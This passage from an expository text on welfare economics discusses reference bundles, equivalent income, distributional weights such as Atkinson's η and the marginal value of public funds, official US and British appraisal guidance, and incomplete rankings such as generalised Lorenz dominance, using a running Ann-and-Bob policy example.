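Fairness criteria that satisfy weak Pareto therefore cannot always favour the person who has less. Suppose Ann has (4, 4), Bob has (8, 8), and the reference bundle is (4, 36). Ann's score is 0.58 and Bob's is 0.38, so Bob counts as worse off even though he has twice as much of everything. With a reference bundle of (13, 13), the scores are 0.31 and 0.62, so Ann counts as worse off. A reference close to what people actually have makes results like the first less likely, but the theorem implies that no reference can rule them out.

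### Is the reference a hidden comparison between people?

These criteria need only ordinal preferences, but who counts as worse off depends on the reference. A critic can argue that choosing a reference is just another way of comparing people. Bosmans and colleagues accept this. Their method treats two people with the same score as equally well off, and they say the choice of reference must rest on value judgements.

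Defenders of the approach reply that it compares people's situations, not their feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that indifference curves are enough if "comparison" covers resources too, although economists had often assumed that any comparison between people must use utilities. Ethical arguments can guide the choice of reference. Da Costa and colleagues call this choice "an ethical matter, rather than an empirical one" and report that most studies use the best possible level, such as perfect health. Two healthy people then rank by income, whatever they think of illness. If the reference were poor health, a healthy person who dreaded illness would count as better off than an equally rich and healthy person who did not.

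Caradonna and Raines (2026) raise a different kind of challenge in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They call utilities comparable only if some change, such as one more unit of a particular good, always adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Equivalent incomes can fail this test even when everyone faces the same reference prices. In their example, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends 80% of its income on good 1. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good 1 or good 2.

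| Measure of total loss | Tax on good 1 | Tax on good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of proportional losses | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Sum of losses in equivalent income | 1.55 | 1.31 |

The first measure uses a common unit, a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, and favours taxing good 1, while the second favours taxing good 2. Caradonna and Raines conclude that adding equivalent incomes requires value judgements from outside the preferences. Their own measure also depends on such a judgement, since it treats a 1% loss as equally important for rich and poor. They acknowledge that several common units may exist and that choosing one can require further ethical judgements.

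The critics are right that using a reference bundle or reference prices involves comparing people. This comparison is more open than a claim about how much satisfaction Bob feels, because anyone can see which bundle or prices the analyst chose and recalculate the results with different ones. But the fruit reform passes with one reasonable-looking bundle and fails with another, so an analyst who reports only one set of results hides a judgement.

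### Measuring equivalent income

The main practical difficulty is finding out what people would give up. Da Costa and colleagues describe a 2013 pilot study in which Fleurbaey and others surveyed 542 people around Marseille. The researchers asked how much less people would have been willing to consume over the past year in exchange for perfect health. Respondents chose from cards showing amounts from nothing to more than €1,500 a month. One in five refused to answer or did not know. A later study asked 2,413 people in France a similar question, with a focus on those with high blood pressure.

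Other researchers ask people to choose between imaginary lives. *Eliciting public preferences across health and wellbeing dimensions* (2024) reports one such experiment with the British public. In it, equivalent income varied by up to 10% with gender and with age, and by 4% with income, though the variation with income was not statistically significant.

A cheaper method infers preferences from surveys of life satisfaction. If satisfaction depends on β × ln(income) + γ × health, then

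y* = y × exp[γ(z − z̄)/β].

If poor health lowers satisfaction by 0.3 points and β is 0.6, a person in poor health has an equivalent income of 61% of their actual income. If people misreport their incomes, the estimate of β may be too low. An estimate of 0.3 would lower the figure to 37%. The method also assumes that people give higher satisfaction scores to the lives they prefer, which researchers cannot test directly. In a British study of urban regeneration, the method gave much higher values than asking people what they would pay.

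## Distributional weights in policy analysis

Equivalent incomes and compensating variations express gains and losses in money, but a pound may matter more to one person than to another. A distributional weight is the value an analyst gives to an extra pound for one person relative to an extra pound for another. Unweighted cost–benefit analysis gives everybody a weight of one. Analysts who want different weights usually take them from a welfare function with one adjustable parameter, so a reader who disagrees with the value judgement behind the parameter can change it and recalculate.

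### The Atkinson welfare function

The British economist Anthony Atkinson introduced the standard function in 1970:

W = Σ cᵢ^(1−η) / (1−η), or Σ ln cᵢ if η = 1,

where cᵢ is person i's income or consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to inequality. If η is zero, W is total output. As η rises, the worst-off count for more and more, and the ranking approaches leximin. An extra unit for person i raises W by cᵢ^(−η). Analysts usually rescale this so that someone with an average income has a weight of one:

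weight of person i = (average income / person i's income)^η.

Under the status quo, Ann has 10 units, Bob has 40 and the average is 25. If η is 1, Ann's weight is 2.5 and Bob's is 0.625, so a unit given to Ann counts four times as much as one given to Bob. If η is 2, it counts 16 times as much.

The function ranks the three policies in four different ways as η rises.

| η | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.51 | Trade reform, status quo, transfer reform |
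| 0.51 to 0.79 | Trade reform, transfer reform, status quo |
| 0.79 to 1.10 | Transfer reform, trade reform, status quo |
| Above 1.10 | Transfer reform, status quo, trade reform |

The American economist Arthur Okun suggested thinking about such choices by imagining money being carried from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, and asking how much could leak before the trip stopped being worthwhile. If Bob has four times as much as Ann, someone whose η is 0.5 would accept a leak of up to half, and someone whose η is 1 would accept a leak of up to three-quarters. People who find the second answer absurd have a reason to choose a lower η.

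Weights calculated at the status quo are accurate only for small changes, such as a new bus route. If an analyst multiplies Ann's loss of 2 and Bob's gain of 12 by those weights, the trade reform passes until η reaches 1.29, although W ranks it below the status quo from 1.10. The error arises because the fixed weights value Bob's twelfth extra unit as highly as his first. With the same weights, the transfer reform passes at any η above 0.29, when the correct threshold is 0.51.

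### Facts and values in the parameter

A utilitarian can treat η as a fact about people, namely how quickly the marginal utility of income falls as income rises. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for weights in these terms. A weighted dollar would represent the same amount of welfare whoever received it. In 2008 the economist Richard Layard and two colleagues used happiness surveys to estimate η at about 1.3, assuming that rich and poor people use the happiness scale in much the same way.

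Others think that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to somebody badly off, even after accounting for diminishing marginal utility. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and the American legal scholar Matthew Adler has done much to turn it into usable formulas. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption and society adds up the logarithms of people's *utilities*. An extra unit of consumption for Ann is then worth 6.4 times a unit for Bob, up from four times under the utilitarian sum. The 6.4 figure assumes that a person with one unit of consumption has zero utility. If the zero point were five units, Ann's unit would be worth 12 times Bob's.

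Adler told Abrahamson and Jitendranath (2023), in *What Public Policy Can Be*, that he and Eric Posner first defended cost–benefit analysis as a rough proxy for overall well-being, because they thought the Kaldor–Hicks test had no moral weight of its own. He later concluded that a welfare function could track well-being better than cost–benefit analysis did. That seems right if the analyst can defend the function, since unweighted sums also contain weights, which nobody has to defend.

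The economist Charles Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, warns that economists may choose a welfare function that justifies a policy they already favour. Manski wants welfare functions to express people's actual preferences, which differ from person to person and may include views about equality. Residents of a poor town and a rich town might then want different things from the same government, and an analyst would have to find out what they want.

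This makes welfare functions reflect the public's preferences more closely, but if the analyst adds up utilities, it also has the odd effect that each person's generosity lowers the weight on their own consumption. Suppose Ann cares only about the logarithm of her own consumption, while Bob puts a weight of 0.7 on the logarithm of his own and 0.3 on the logarithm of hers. The total is 1.3 ln a + 0.7 ln b, where a and b are their consumption, and the transfer reform ranks first. If Ann is generous and Bob selfish instead, the weights swap and the trade reform ranks first. An analyst could avoid this by leaving out concern for others, but would then no longer be using people's actual preferences. Manski also accepts that some people may want to discriminate against certain groups, and a function that faithfully reflected everyone's preferences would count that wish too.

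### Weights inferred from taxes

Economists can use surveys to ask people about their values directly. Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, for instance, had respondents compare families and say which one deserved a tax break more. Another approach, the inverse-optimum method, starts from a government's actual tax schedule and calculates the weights that would make it the best one. This reverses the procedure in optimal taxation research, which calculates the best schedule from a given set of weights.

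In the transfer reform, Bob gives up 1.5 units for every unit that reaches Ann. If a government could transfer slightly more or less at that rate but chooses not to, it is acting as if a unit for Ann were worth 1.5 units for Bob, which corresponds to an η of 0.29. With these weights, the trade reform passes because Bob's gain of 12 exceeds Ann's weighted loss of 3 (1.5 times 2).

The American economist Nathaniel Hendren estimated such weights from 2012 US tax returns and found that a dollar for the poor counts roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar for the rich. The weights differ because people change how much they earn in response to taxes. Giving the poor an extra dollar through the tax system costs the government more than a dollar, because some people earn less in order to qualify, while a dollar of tax cuts for the rich costs less than a dollar, because they earn more and pay tax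 on the extra income. With these weights, American income growth since 1979 is 15–20% lower than the unweighted figure, and the United States is poorer than Austria or the Netherlands despite its higher average income.

Existing taxes are weak evidence of a society's values, because they also reflect lobbying, old compromises and mistaken beliefs about how people will respond. Analysts also cannot use the method to criticise the tax system, because it depends on the assumption that the system is already optimal.

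Hendren's own interpretation avoids this problem by treating the weights as prices. The government could turn a dollar of benefit to the poor into $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. This interpretation improves on Kaldor's test by including the cost of redistribution, but the compensation is still hypothetical.

The cost of redistributing money through taxes can differ greatly from the value of doing so. If η is 1.3, a dollar is worth 20 times as much to one household as to another with ten times its income. Anyone who accepts both that figure and Hendren's estimate should conclude that the government ought to redistribute more through taxes, because the gain is worth much more than it costs.

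### The marginal value of public funds

Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser used the same reasoning in 2020 to compare 133 American policies. For each one they calculated the marginal value of public funds, or MVPF:

MVPF = what the policy is worth to its recipients / its net cost to the government.

Net cost includes later changes in tax revenue and benefit payments. One of Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's cases is admission to Florida International University. The economist Seth Zimmerman compared applicants whose school grades fell just above and just below the cut-off, and found that admission raised these students' earnings by 22% between eight and 14 years after they left school. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser compared the extra tax on those earnings with what the government spent on the students' education. The tax more than covered the spending, so the net cost was negative. They call the MVPF infinite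 in such cases, since the students gained and taxpayers did not lose.

Most policies cost something. Across the 133 policies studied, investments in the health and education of poor children had an average marginal value of public funds (MVPF) above 5, while the MVPFs of policies for adults were mostly between 0.5 and 2.

Which of two policies with finite MVPFs is better depends on how much weight society gives the people each one helps. Suppose a training programme for people like Ann costs $1,000 each, is worth $900 to them and brings in $100 of extra tax, so its MVPF is 900/900 = 1. A tax cut for people like Bob costs $1,000 each, is worth $1,000 to them and brings back $200, so its MVPF is 1,000/800 = 1.25. Paying for the training by cancelling the tax cut takes $1.25 from Bob for each dollar it gives Ann. Society should do it only if Ann's weight is more than 1.25 times Bob's. A government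 can use the MVPFs to calculate how large the weight must be, and for many choices a rough idea of the weight will be enough.

The ratio also assumes that the policymaker can spend the extra revenue. Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios (2024) show in *Optimal Policy Reforms* that the MVPF, multiplied by the recipients' weight, is then the right guide to reform. When the policymaker does not control that revenue, as when a city pays for training but the national treasury collects the extra tax, they recommend a weighted measure of net social benefit.

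### Generalised weights and Sher's proof

Many people's views about taxes do not fit a function of income alone. They may think that someone who has already paid a lot of tax deserves relief, or that nobody should count for less because of a disadvantaged childhood. In 2016 Saez and Stantcheva proposed letting analysts write such views straight into the weights, without any welfare function behind them. If gᵢ is person i's weight and ΔTᵢ is the change in their tax, a small reform that leaves total revenue unchanged is desirable when

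Σ gᵢ ΔTᵢ < 0.

Libertarian weights rise with the amount of tax a person pays. Weights for eliminating poverty equal one for people below the poverty line and zero for people above it. Weights for equality of opportunity depend on a person's rank among people from the same background. As long as every weight is positive, a tax system that no small reform can improve, judged by those weights, also allows no small Pareto improvement. The approach seemed to combine many moral views with efficiency.

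Sher (2024), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that this combination can lead to inconsistent comparisons. The weights apply only to small reforms, but a series of small reforms adds up to a large one. Unless the weights have essentially the structure that a utilitarian would give them, some series of reforms, each judged an improvement, leads from one tax policy to a second, then to a third, and then back to the first.

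Libertarian weights provide a simple example of this problem. Suppose Bob and Carol have the same skills and tastes, and each would earn $100,000 if extra work brought no extra tax. Under a 20% income tax, each would work less, earn $80,000 and pay $16,000. Each would be just as happy earning $100,000 and paying a fixed tax of $18,000 as under the income tax. The government can tax the two differently because they live in different regions.

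| Step | Bob's tax | Carol's tax | Verdict of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: Bob pays a fixed tax, Carol a percentage | $18,000 | $16,000 | |
| Shift $500 of tax from Bob to Carol | $17,500 | $16,500 | Better, since Bob pays more |
| Gradually swap the two types of tax | $15,500 | $18,500 | Neutral, since neither is better or worse off |
| Shift $500 of tax from Carol to Bob | $16,000 | $18,000 | Better, since Carol pays more |
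| Gradually swap the types back | $18,000 | $16,000 | Neutral |

The government has made two improvements and is back where it started. Total revenue was $34,000 throughout. The inconsistency arises because the weight depends on tax paid, which can change while a person's utility stays the same.

Sher argues that the weights must do more than test the tax system a country already has, because an analyst who finds a desirable reform will want to know where to stop, and that requires comparing other tax systems. The proof also means that the weights cannot represent a person with consistent but non-utilitarian views, because at some point they must rank tax systems in a circle, which consistent views never do. Sher suggests that someone who cares about fairness for its own sake should be willing to accept a fairer tax system even if it leaves everybody slightly worse off. This position openly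 violates the Pareto principle, and few economists will like it, but it is coherent. A society could also follow moral rules about taxation without ranking every possible tax system.

### Splitting efficiency from redistribution

An analyst who does use a welfare function may want to show how much of the result comes from the weights. Dávila and Schaab (2025), in *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals*, split the effect of a small change into two parts. Let gᵢ now be person i's gain in money, and scale the weights ωᵢ so that they average one. Then

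Σ ωᵢgᵢ = Σ gᵢ + Σ (ωᵢ − 1)gᵢ.

The first term on the right is efficiency and the second is redistribution. If η is 1, Ann's scaled weight is 1.6 and Bob's is 0.4. Treating the two reforms as if they were small changes gives these results.

| Policy | Efficiency | Redistribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade reform | 10 | −8.4 | 1.6 |
| Transfer reform | −5 | 15 | 10 |

Raising η to 2 would lower the trade reform's redistribution term to −12.4 and make the total negative, but the efficiency term would still be 10. *Welfare Accounting* (Dávila and Schaab, 2024) stresses that the efficiency term doesn't change with such ethical choices. People with different ethical views can therefore agree on the efficiency column and argue only about the redistribution column. The efficiency term can be split further, for example into the gain from moving a good to people who value it more and the gain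 from producing more with the same resources.

However, the efficiency term is a sum of money gains, so markups can make it change under pure redistribution, as they do with real GDP. If Ann's good sells for 50% more than it costs to make and Bob's sells at cost, moving $1 of work from his good to hers appears to raise efficiency by 50 cents. The two changes would cancel out if the analyst measured them in hours of work. The split therefore depends on the unit of measurement, though not on the welfare function.

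Baqaee and Burstein point out that for large changes the size of each part can also depend on the path taken, as real GDP does. If welfare is the product of two numbers, and the first rises from 1 to 2 while the second rises from 1 to 3, welfare rises by 5. The first number accounts for 1 of the 5 if it rises before the second, and for 3 if it rises after. The total is the same either way, so this is a problem only for people who want to report efficiency separately.

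### Official guidance in the United States and Britain

American agencies follow a document called Circular A-4 when they analyse regulations. The version of 17 September 2003 let them describe who gains and who loses, but their main estimates added up unweighted dollars. A revision of 9 November 2023 gave them the option of weighting each income group by

(median income of the group / US median income)^(−1.4).

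According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most other final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025).

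The weights had critics before then. In *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's*, Viscusi objected that the weights turned an analysis of efficiency into a programme of redistribution. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, recommended keeping market values for the main estimates and showing the effects on different groups beside them. In *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) point to gaps in data and modelling.

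Distributional weights raise a difficulty for rules that save lives. American agencies usually put the same dollar value on every life, whatever the person's income. This already departs from willingness to pay, since poor people can't afford to pay as much for safety. An analyst who then applied the 2023 weights would value the life of someone with half the median income at 2.6 times the life of someone with the median income.

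Britain has kept its distributional weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current guide to judging public spending, uses almost the same formula with a parameter of 1.3. Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. They may then apply weights, but must also show the unweighted results.

| Household income | British weight (1.3) | US weight, 2023 (1.4) |
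|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The Treasury uses a different value for the same elasticity when it compares people at different times. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes a value of 1.0, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Because future generations are expected to be richer, the lower figure gives them more weight. The Treasury presents both of its values as estimates of how fast marginal utility falls, and if that is what they are, they ought to match. They could differ if they instead reflected a government's choice to care less about inequality between generations than within one.

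The difference changes the verdict on the trade reform. With status quo weights and a parameter of 1.0, the reform shows a gain of 2.5 units. With 1.3 it shows a loss of 0.07 units, and with the American value of 1.4 it shows a loss of 1.0. An analyst who reported only one of these results would make the verdict look more certain than it is.

It can also be hard to find out whose income to use. If a faster bus service raises rents in a poor district, some of the benefit goes to landlords, and weighting by passengers' income would overstate the benefit to the poor. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines how benefits pass between markets in this way.

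### Kaplow's case for leaving redistribution to taxes

The economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argues that analysts should not use distributional weights to evaluate regulations, even if society cares a great deal about inequality. He set out the argument with Steven Shavell in 1994 and has developed it since.

Suppose a rule costs each rich person $100 and is worth $80 to each poor person, and there are as many rich people as poor people. If benefits to the poor count twice as much as costs to the rich, the rule passes. But the government could instead tax each rich person $100, pay each poor person $80, and share out the remaining $20 per pair. Everyone could then be better off than under the rule, so the tax is better whatever weights one prefers.

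In reply to the objection that taxes discourage work, Kaplow and Shavell argue that the rule does so just as much. Under either one, somebody who earns enough to move from the poor group to the rich one gives up a benefit of $80 and takes on a cost of $100. The rule also wastes $20, which the tax does not.

The argument assumes that people with the same income gain or lose about the same amount from the rule, which was not true of the textile worker and the nurse after the China shock. It also assumes that the rule doesn't affect how much people want to work in some other way, as a rule about childcare might.

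Kaplow's argument depends above all on the government actually changing the tax, and his critics doubt that it will. The legal scholar Zachary Liscow has argued that voters and politicians tend to consider policies one at a time, so nobody adjusts the income tax when a ministry builds a road through a rich district. If unweighted analysis repeatedly favours the rich and taxes stay the same, the poor lose. A supporter of Kaplow can answer that legislators may offset any redistribution that regulators attempt, in which case weighting would leave the distribution unchanged and the wasteful rules in place. Which of these happens depends on politics and may differ between a small safety rule and a national trade reform.

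Hemel (2025) accepts that the choice depends on political conditions and values, but insists that analysts treat the costs and benefits of redistribution alike. In the example, a weight of two turns a loss of $20 into a gain of $60. If the rule also leads people to work less and tax revenue falls by $30, an analyst who counts the $60 should subtract the $30. Traditional analysis of regulations leaves out both the benefit of greater equality and the cost of reduced work, which is at least consistent, whereas counting only one of them biases the result.

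American practice makes it harder to follow Kaplow's advice. If governments are to redistribute through taxes, they should judge tax rules partly by whom the rules help and how much they raise. But standard cost–benefit analysis treats a tax payment as a transfer that cancels out. In *Reforming regulation*, Leiserson describes Treasury measures from 2024 against tax avoidance by large partnerships. Officials expected the measures to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration proposed to reverse one part, its analysis counted $163 million in paperwork savings and no other material economic effect. Leiserson would drop the cost–benefit requirement for such rules and let agencies choose a more suitable analysis. The executive order that ended the 2023 weights moved away from that approach by also restoring a 2018 agreement on White House review of tax regulations.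 Under these arrangements, analysts may not weight a regulation in favour of the poor or count redistribution as a benefit of a tax rule.

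## Incomplete rankings and how many policies they can decide

Distributional weights give an analyst a complete ranking, but anyone who disputes the weights can dispute the ranking. A more cautious analyst could rank one policy above another only when it does better under every reasonable set of weights, and leave the other pairs unranked. This approach is useful only if fairly modest judgements about the weights are enough to decide a good share of real choices.

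### The policy paralysis problem

The Pareto comparison requires the fewest judgements and leaves the most pairs of policies unranked. In a country with millions of people who buy thousands of goods, almost any change in taxes or prices hurts somebody. Michael Mandler (2000), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility and the policy paralysis problem*, shows that this problem gets worse when a government doesn't know exactly what its citizens are like.

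Mandler's policymaker has a list of possible models of the economy, called states, and a probability for each. People's characteristics can differ between states. Mandler compares two tests of whether a policy is optimal. A policy passes the Pareto test if no other policy helps someone without hurting someone else, and it passes the welfare-function test if it maximises some welfare function. The tests agree when the policymaker knows everyone's characteristics. Under uncertainty, almost every status quo fails the Pareto test, provided that each person has a single ranking of policies that takes all the states into account. But if the states are diverse enough, every policy passes the welfare-function test, which is policy paralysis.

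Suppose a reform makes tea cheaper and coffee more expensive, and the government is 99% sure that Ann drinks tea. Her utility rises by one if she drinks tea and falls by one if she drinks coffee, so on average it rises by 0.98. But Ann would have different preferences as a tea drinker than as a coffee drinker, and ordinal utility doesn't fix the scale of one utility relative to the other. A welfare function that multiplies the coffee drinker's utility by 100 puts the average change at 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and ranks the reform below the status quo. If the chance that she drinks coffee were one in a million, a larger multiplier would do the same. The probabilities therefore don't affect Mandler's result, and even a tiny amount of uncertainty can cause paralysis.

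The Pareto test avoids this problem because somebody has already decided how the tea drinker's gain compares with the coffee drinker's loss. That comparison is as hard as comparing two people, and Mandler considers the need for it a drawback.

Mandler (2004), in *Policy effectiveness*, traces the paralysis to adding extra states to a model, a method he calls problematic, and finds that in some cases at least some policies remain suboptimal. But any policy close enough to an optimal one is also optimal, so small changes in the economy usually give a government no reason to respond. An exception arises when production is inefficient to begin with. Mandler (1999), in *Simple pareto-improving policies*, finds that a government can then make Pareto improvements without any information about individuals, by letting the prices consumers pay differ from the prices producers receive.

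### Comparisons that are enough to escape

People may also be unsure of their own preferences. Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay £5 for another hectare of parkland but want £15 to give one up. If land costs £10,000 a hectare, neither enlarging nor shrinking the park is worthwhile, whatever its present size. In *The Trouble with Welfare Economics*, Mandler (2025) argues that such gaps make a wide range of policies optimal. He adds that cost–benefit analysts hide the problem by using only people's lowest valuations, which biases them against public goods. In this example, they would value a hectare at £5,000 and recommend selling it.

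Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, proposes a solution that does not require resolving people's own uncertainty. The planner compares what different people gain from the same group of goods, such as food or medicine, but does not have to decide how food compares with medicine.

For example, Ann has seven units of food and five of medicine, and Bob has five of food and seven of medicine. Each gets logarithmic utility from each good, but neither is sure how to weigh the two, and either good might matter up to twice as much as the other. No trade is certain to benefit both, so the allocation counts as Pareto efficient. A planner who thinks that the same amount of food would do Ann and Bob equal good, and likewise for medicine, would give each of them six units of both. This division maximises total utility from each good, so the relative importance of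 the two goods doesn't matter.

The planner's ranking still has gaps, because it may not compare two allocations when one shares food better and the other shares medicine better, but it has a single best allocation. Mandler proves that there is a single best allocation whenever the benefit of each group of goods depends only on the goods in that group and extra units bring diminishing benefits. If the benefit of one group also depends on goods in another, there can be several optima, but the number of dimensions in which they vary is always less than the number of goods. With ten goods and a million people, allocations can vary in nearly ten million dimensions, but the utilitarian optima can vary in at most nine.

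The planner still has to decide who benefits more from an extra unit of food. In an economy with one good, as in the three-policy example, this is the only question in dispute.

### Partial comparability

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that economists had considered only two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements lie in between. Someone can be confident that Rome lost more from burning than Nero gained from playing his fiddle, even if they can't say exactly how much of Nero's pleasure would offset a given amount of other Romans' pain.

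One way to make this precise is to let L be the collection of all the sets of weights that people consider reasonable. State x then ranks at least as high as state y if

Σ λᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) ≥ 0 for every set of weights λ in L.

If L contains only one set of weights, this is an ordinary weighted sum, and the ranking is complete. If L contains every set of positive weights, only Pareto improvements count as better. In between, the ranking is still transitive, because if x beats y and y beats z under every set of weights in L, then x also beats z under every set. Unlike incomplete rankings under Arrow's other conditions, it doesn't require an oligarchy, because the weights compare people's gains.

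In the three-policy example, suppose a unit of consumption for Ann counts as much as w units for Bob. The transfer reform gives Ann 10 units and takes 15 from Bob, so it beats the status quo if w is above 1.5. Compared with the trade reform, it gives Ann 12 more units and Bob 27 fewer, so it beats the trade reform if w is above 2.25. The trade reform takes 2 units from Ann and gives Bob 12, so it beats the status quo if w is below 6.

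| Agreed range for w | Transfer reform or status quo | Transfer or trade reform | Trade reform or status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 5 | Transfer | Transfer | Trade |
| 3 to 10 | Transfer | Transfer | Undecided |
| 1 to 4 | Undecided | Undecided | Trade |
| 1 to 10 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The range from 3 to 10 is much wider than the range from 1 to 4 but decides more pairs, because only one of the three thresholds falls inside it. It also identifies the transfer reform as the best policy, so a government that can adopt that reform doesn't need to rank the remaining pair. The range from 1 to 4 rules out the status quo but doesn't identify a best policy.

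People may disagree about the degree of inequality aversion rather than about a fixed weight. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, describe criteria that use a set of welfare functions, each with a different degree of aversion, and rank two states only when every function ranks them the same way. With the Atkinson function, for example, the transfer reform comes first at every value of η that British and American officials have used, but whether the trade reform improves on the status quo depends on which of those values is used.

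### Generalised Lorenz dominance

Analysts can also avoid naming a range. Line people up from poorest to richest and add up their incomes one person at a time. One distribution has generalised Lorenz dominance over another of the same population size if its running total is at least as high at every point and higher somewhere. (For populations of different sizes, analysts divide the totals by the number of people.)

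The British economist Anthony Shorrocks showed in 1983 that the welfare functions that always agree with this ranking are those that treat people symmetrically, increase with each person's income, and increase when a richer person transfers income to a poorer one without reversing their positions. The Atkinson function meets these conditions at every η above zero. Magdalou and Moyes, in *Social Welfare, Inequality and Deprivation*, describe dominance as a widely accepted first step that analysts can supplement with other criteria.

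| Policy | Poorest person's consumption | Both people's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 50 |
| Trade reform | 8 | 60 |
| Transfer reform | 20 | 45 |

Dominance ranks none of the three, because in any pair of policies, the one that gives Ann more has the lower total. With two people, and Ann always the poorer, dominance is equivalent to allowing every weight from 1 to infinity, and all three thresholds lie in that range. It would rank a transfer of four units from Bob to Ann as an improvement if nothing were lost, since the running totals would go from 10 and 50 to 14 and 50. If even a hundredth of a unit were lost, it could not rank the two states.

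Moore concludes in *Ranking income distributions using the geometric mean and a related general measure* that dominance gives much less weight to equality than to efficiency, because it never contradicts a rule that ranks distributions by average income and uses inequality only to break ties. But dominance never contradicts leximin either, so the same reasoning would show that it gives much less weight to efficiency than to equality. It is better to think of dominance as ranking one distribution above another only when both rules agree.

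### How many comparisons dominance decides

Researchers have counted how often these methods give an answer. Moore reports John Bishop, John Formby and Paul Thistle's results for two international data sets. Bishop, Formby and Smith (1993) compared ten Western countries in *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty*. Aaberge, Havnes and Mogstad (2014) compared British household incomes in 14 years between 1994 and 2010 in *A Theory for Ranking Distribution Functions*.

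The table also includes rank dominance, a stricter test that compares the poorest person with the poorest, the second-poorest with the second-poorest, and so on.

| Comparison | Decided by rank dominance | Decided by generalised Lorenz dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, two data sets | 75–78% | 82–84% |
| Ten Western countries | Over 50% | Over 75% |
| Britain in different years | – | 45 of 91 pairs |

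The high figures for countries probably overstate how useful dominance is for choosing policies. Rank dominance, which doesn't take inequality into account, is already enough to rank most of the pairs, often because one country is richer at every level. A typical reform changes incomes by much less than the differences between countries, and some people gain while others lose. Even among countries, Japan dominated 16 others but could not be ranked against nine.

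Dominance also does not depend on who holds each position. A reform that moved Ann and Bob from (10, 40) to (45, 12) would pass both tests, although Bob would lose 28 units. Comparing distributions anonymously is a substantial value judgement, and it is much of the reason dominance can rank more policies than the Pareto comparison can.

Narrower questions, such as which country has less poverty, are easier to answer. Atkinson (1987) argued that people will disagree about where to draw the poverty line and that analysts should openly recognise this, even if they can then rank only some cases. If one country has a smaller share of people below every proposed line, it has less poverty by this measure whichever line is used. When Bishop and colleagues compared only the lower parts of the distributions, they could rank up to 98% of them.

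### What one more assumption buys

Aaberge and colleagues measured how much more an analyst can decide by adding an assumption. They use welfare functions that give each income a weight based on its rank, with the heaviest weight on the poorest. Generalised Lorenz dominance requires all such functions to agree. The analyst can then narrow the family in either of two ways:

- Upward dominance assumes that a transfer between two poor people does more good than an equal transfer between two rich people the same number of places apart.
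- Downward dominance assumes the opposite.

In the British data, the basic form of upward dominance settled hardly any of the open pairs, while downward dominance settled all but one. But not everyone will accept the assumption behind downward dominance. Aaberge and colleagues suggest that it suits someone concerned with top incomes, and many people who dislike inequality worry most about inequality near the bottom.

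For Ann and Bob, the downward assumption limits the weight on the poorer person to between 1 and 3, and the upward assumption puts it above 3. Downward dominance therefore ranks the trade reform above the status quo and leaves the other pairs unranked. Upward dominance ranks the transfer reform above both alternatives but cannot rank those two against each other.

In the 1990s, Connecticut randomly assigned 2,396 welfare recipients to Jobs First and others to the existing system. Jobs First let people keep their full benefits while they earned less than the federal poverty line, but it stopped payments after 21 months. Aaberge and colleagues compared average incomes over four years, including benefits, and found that generalised Lorenz dominance could not rank the two programmes. Which one ranks higher can therefore depend on the choice of a further criterion.

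Downward dominance favours Jobs First. Under a welfare function that agrees with it and gives the 30th percentile 1.4 times the median's weight, the gain is about 11%. Upward dominance decides the case only after the analyst strengthens it many times, and then it favours the old system. Under the matching welfare function, which gives the 30th percentile more than ten times the median's weight and the 5th percentile 89 times, Jobs First causes a loss of 14%. Under this approach, therefore, only someone who gives very strong priority to the poorest recipients would prefer the old system.

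### Whether gaps are acceptable

A government has to choose a policy even when its criterion doesn't rank the options, and it often leaves things as they are. *The Hard Problem and the Tyranny of the Loser* uses climate change as an example. Future generations cannot compensate people alive today, so unless the people who would lose from action to slow warming care enough about their descendants, any such action leaves some living person worse off, and a government that insisted on Pareto improvements would do nothing.

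In *The Unsolvable Dilemma of a Paretian Policymaker*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2004) see a basic conflict between consistency and completeness, because a method that never violates the Pareto principle may have no answer to important problems. But a weighted sum of utilities never violates the principle and always gives an answer. The ranking becomes incomplete when people cannot agree on the weights.

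Gaps in the ranking favour the status quo only if the government also requires a reform to rank above it. If two policies are unranked, the ranking gives no more reason to keep the old one than to adopt the new one. The government could instead discard every option that ranks below another and vote on the rest. With an agreed range from 1 to 4, it would discard the status quo and vote on the two reforms.

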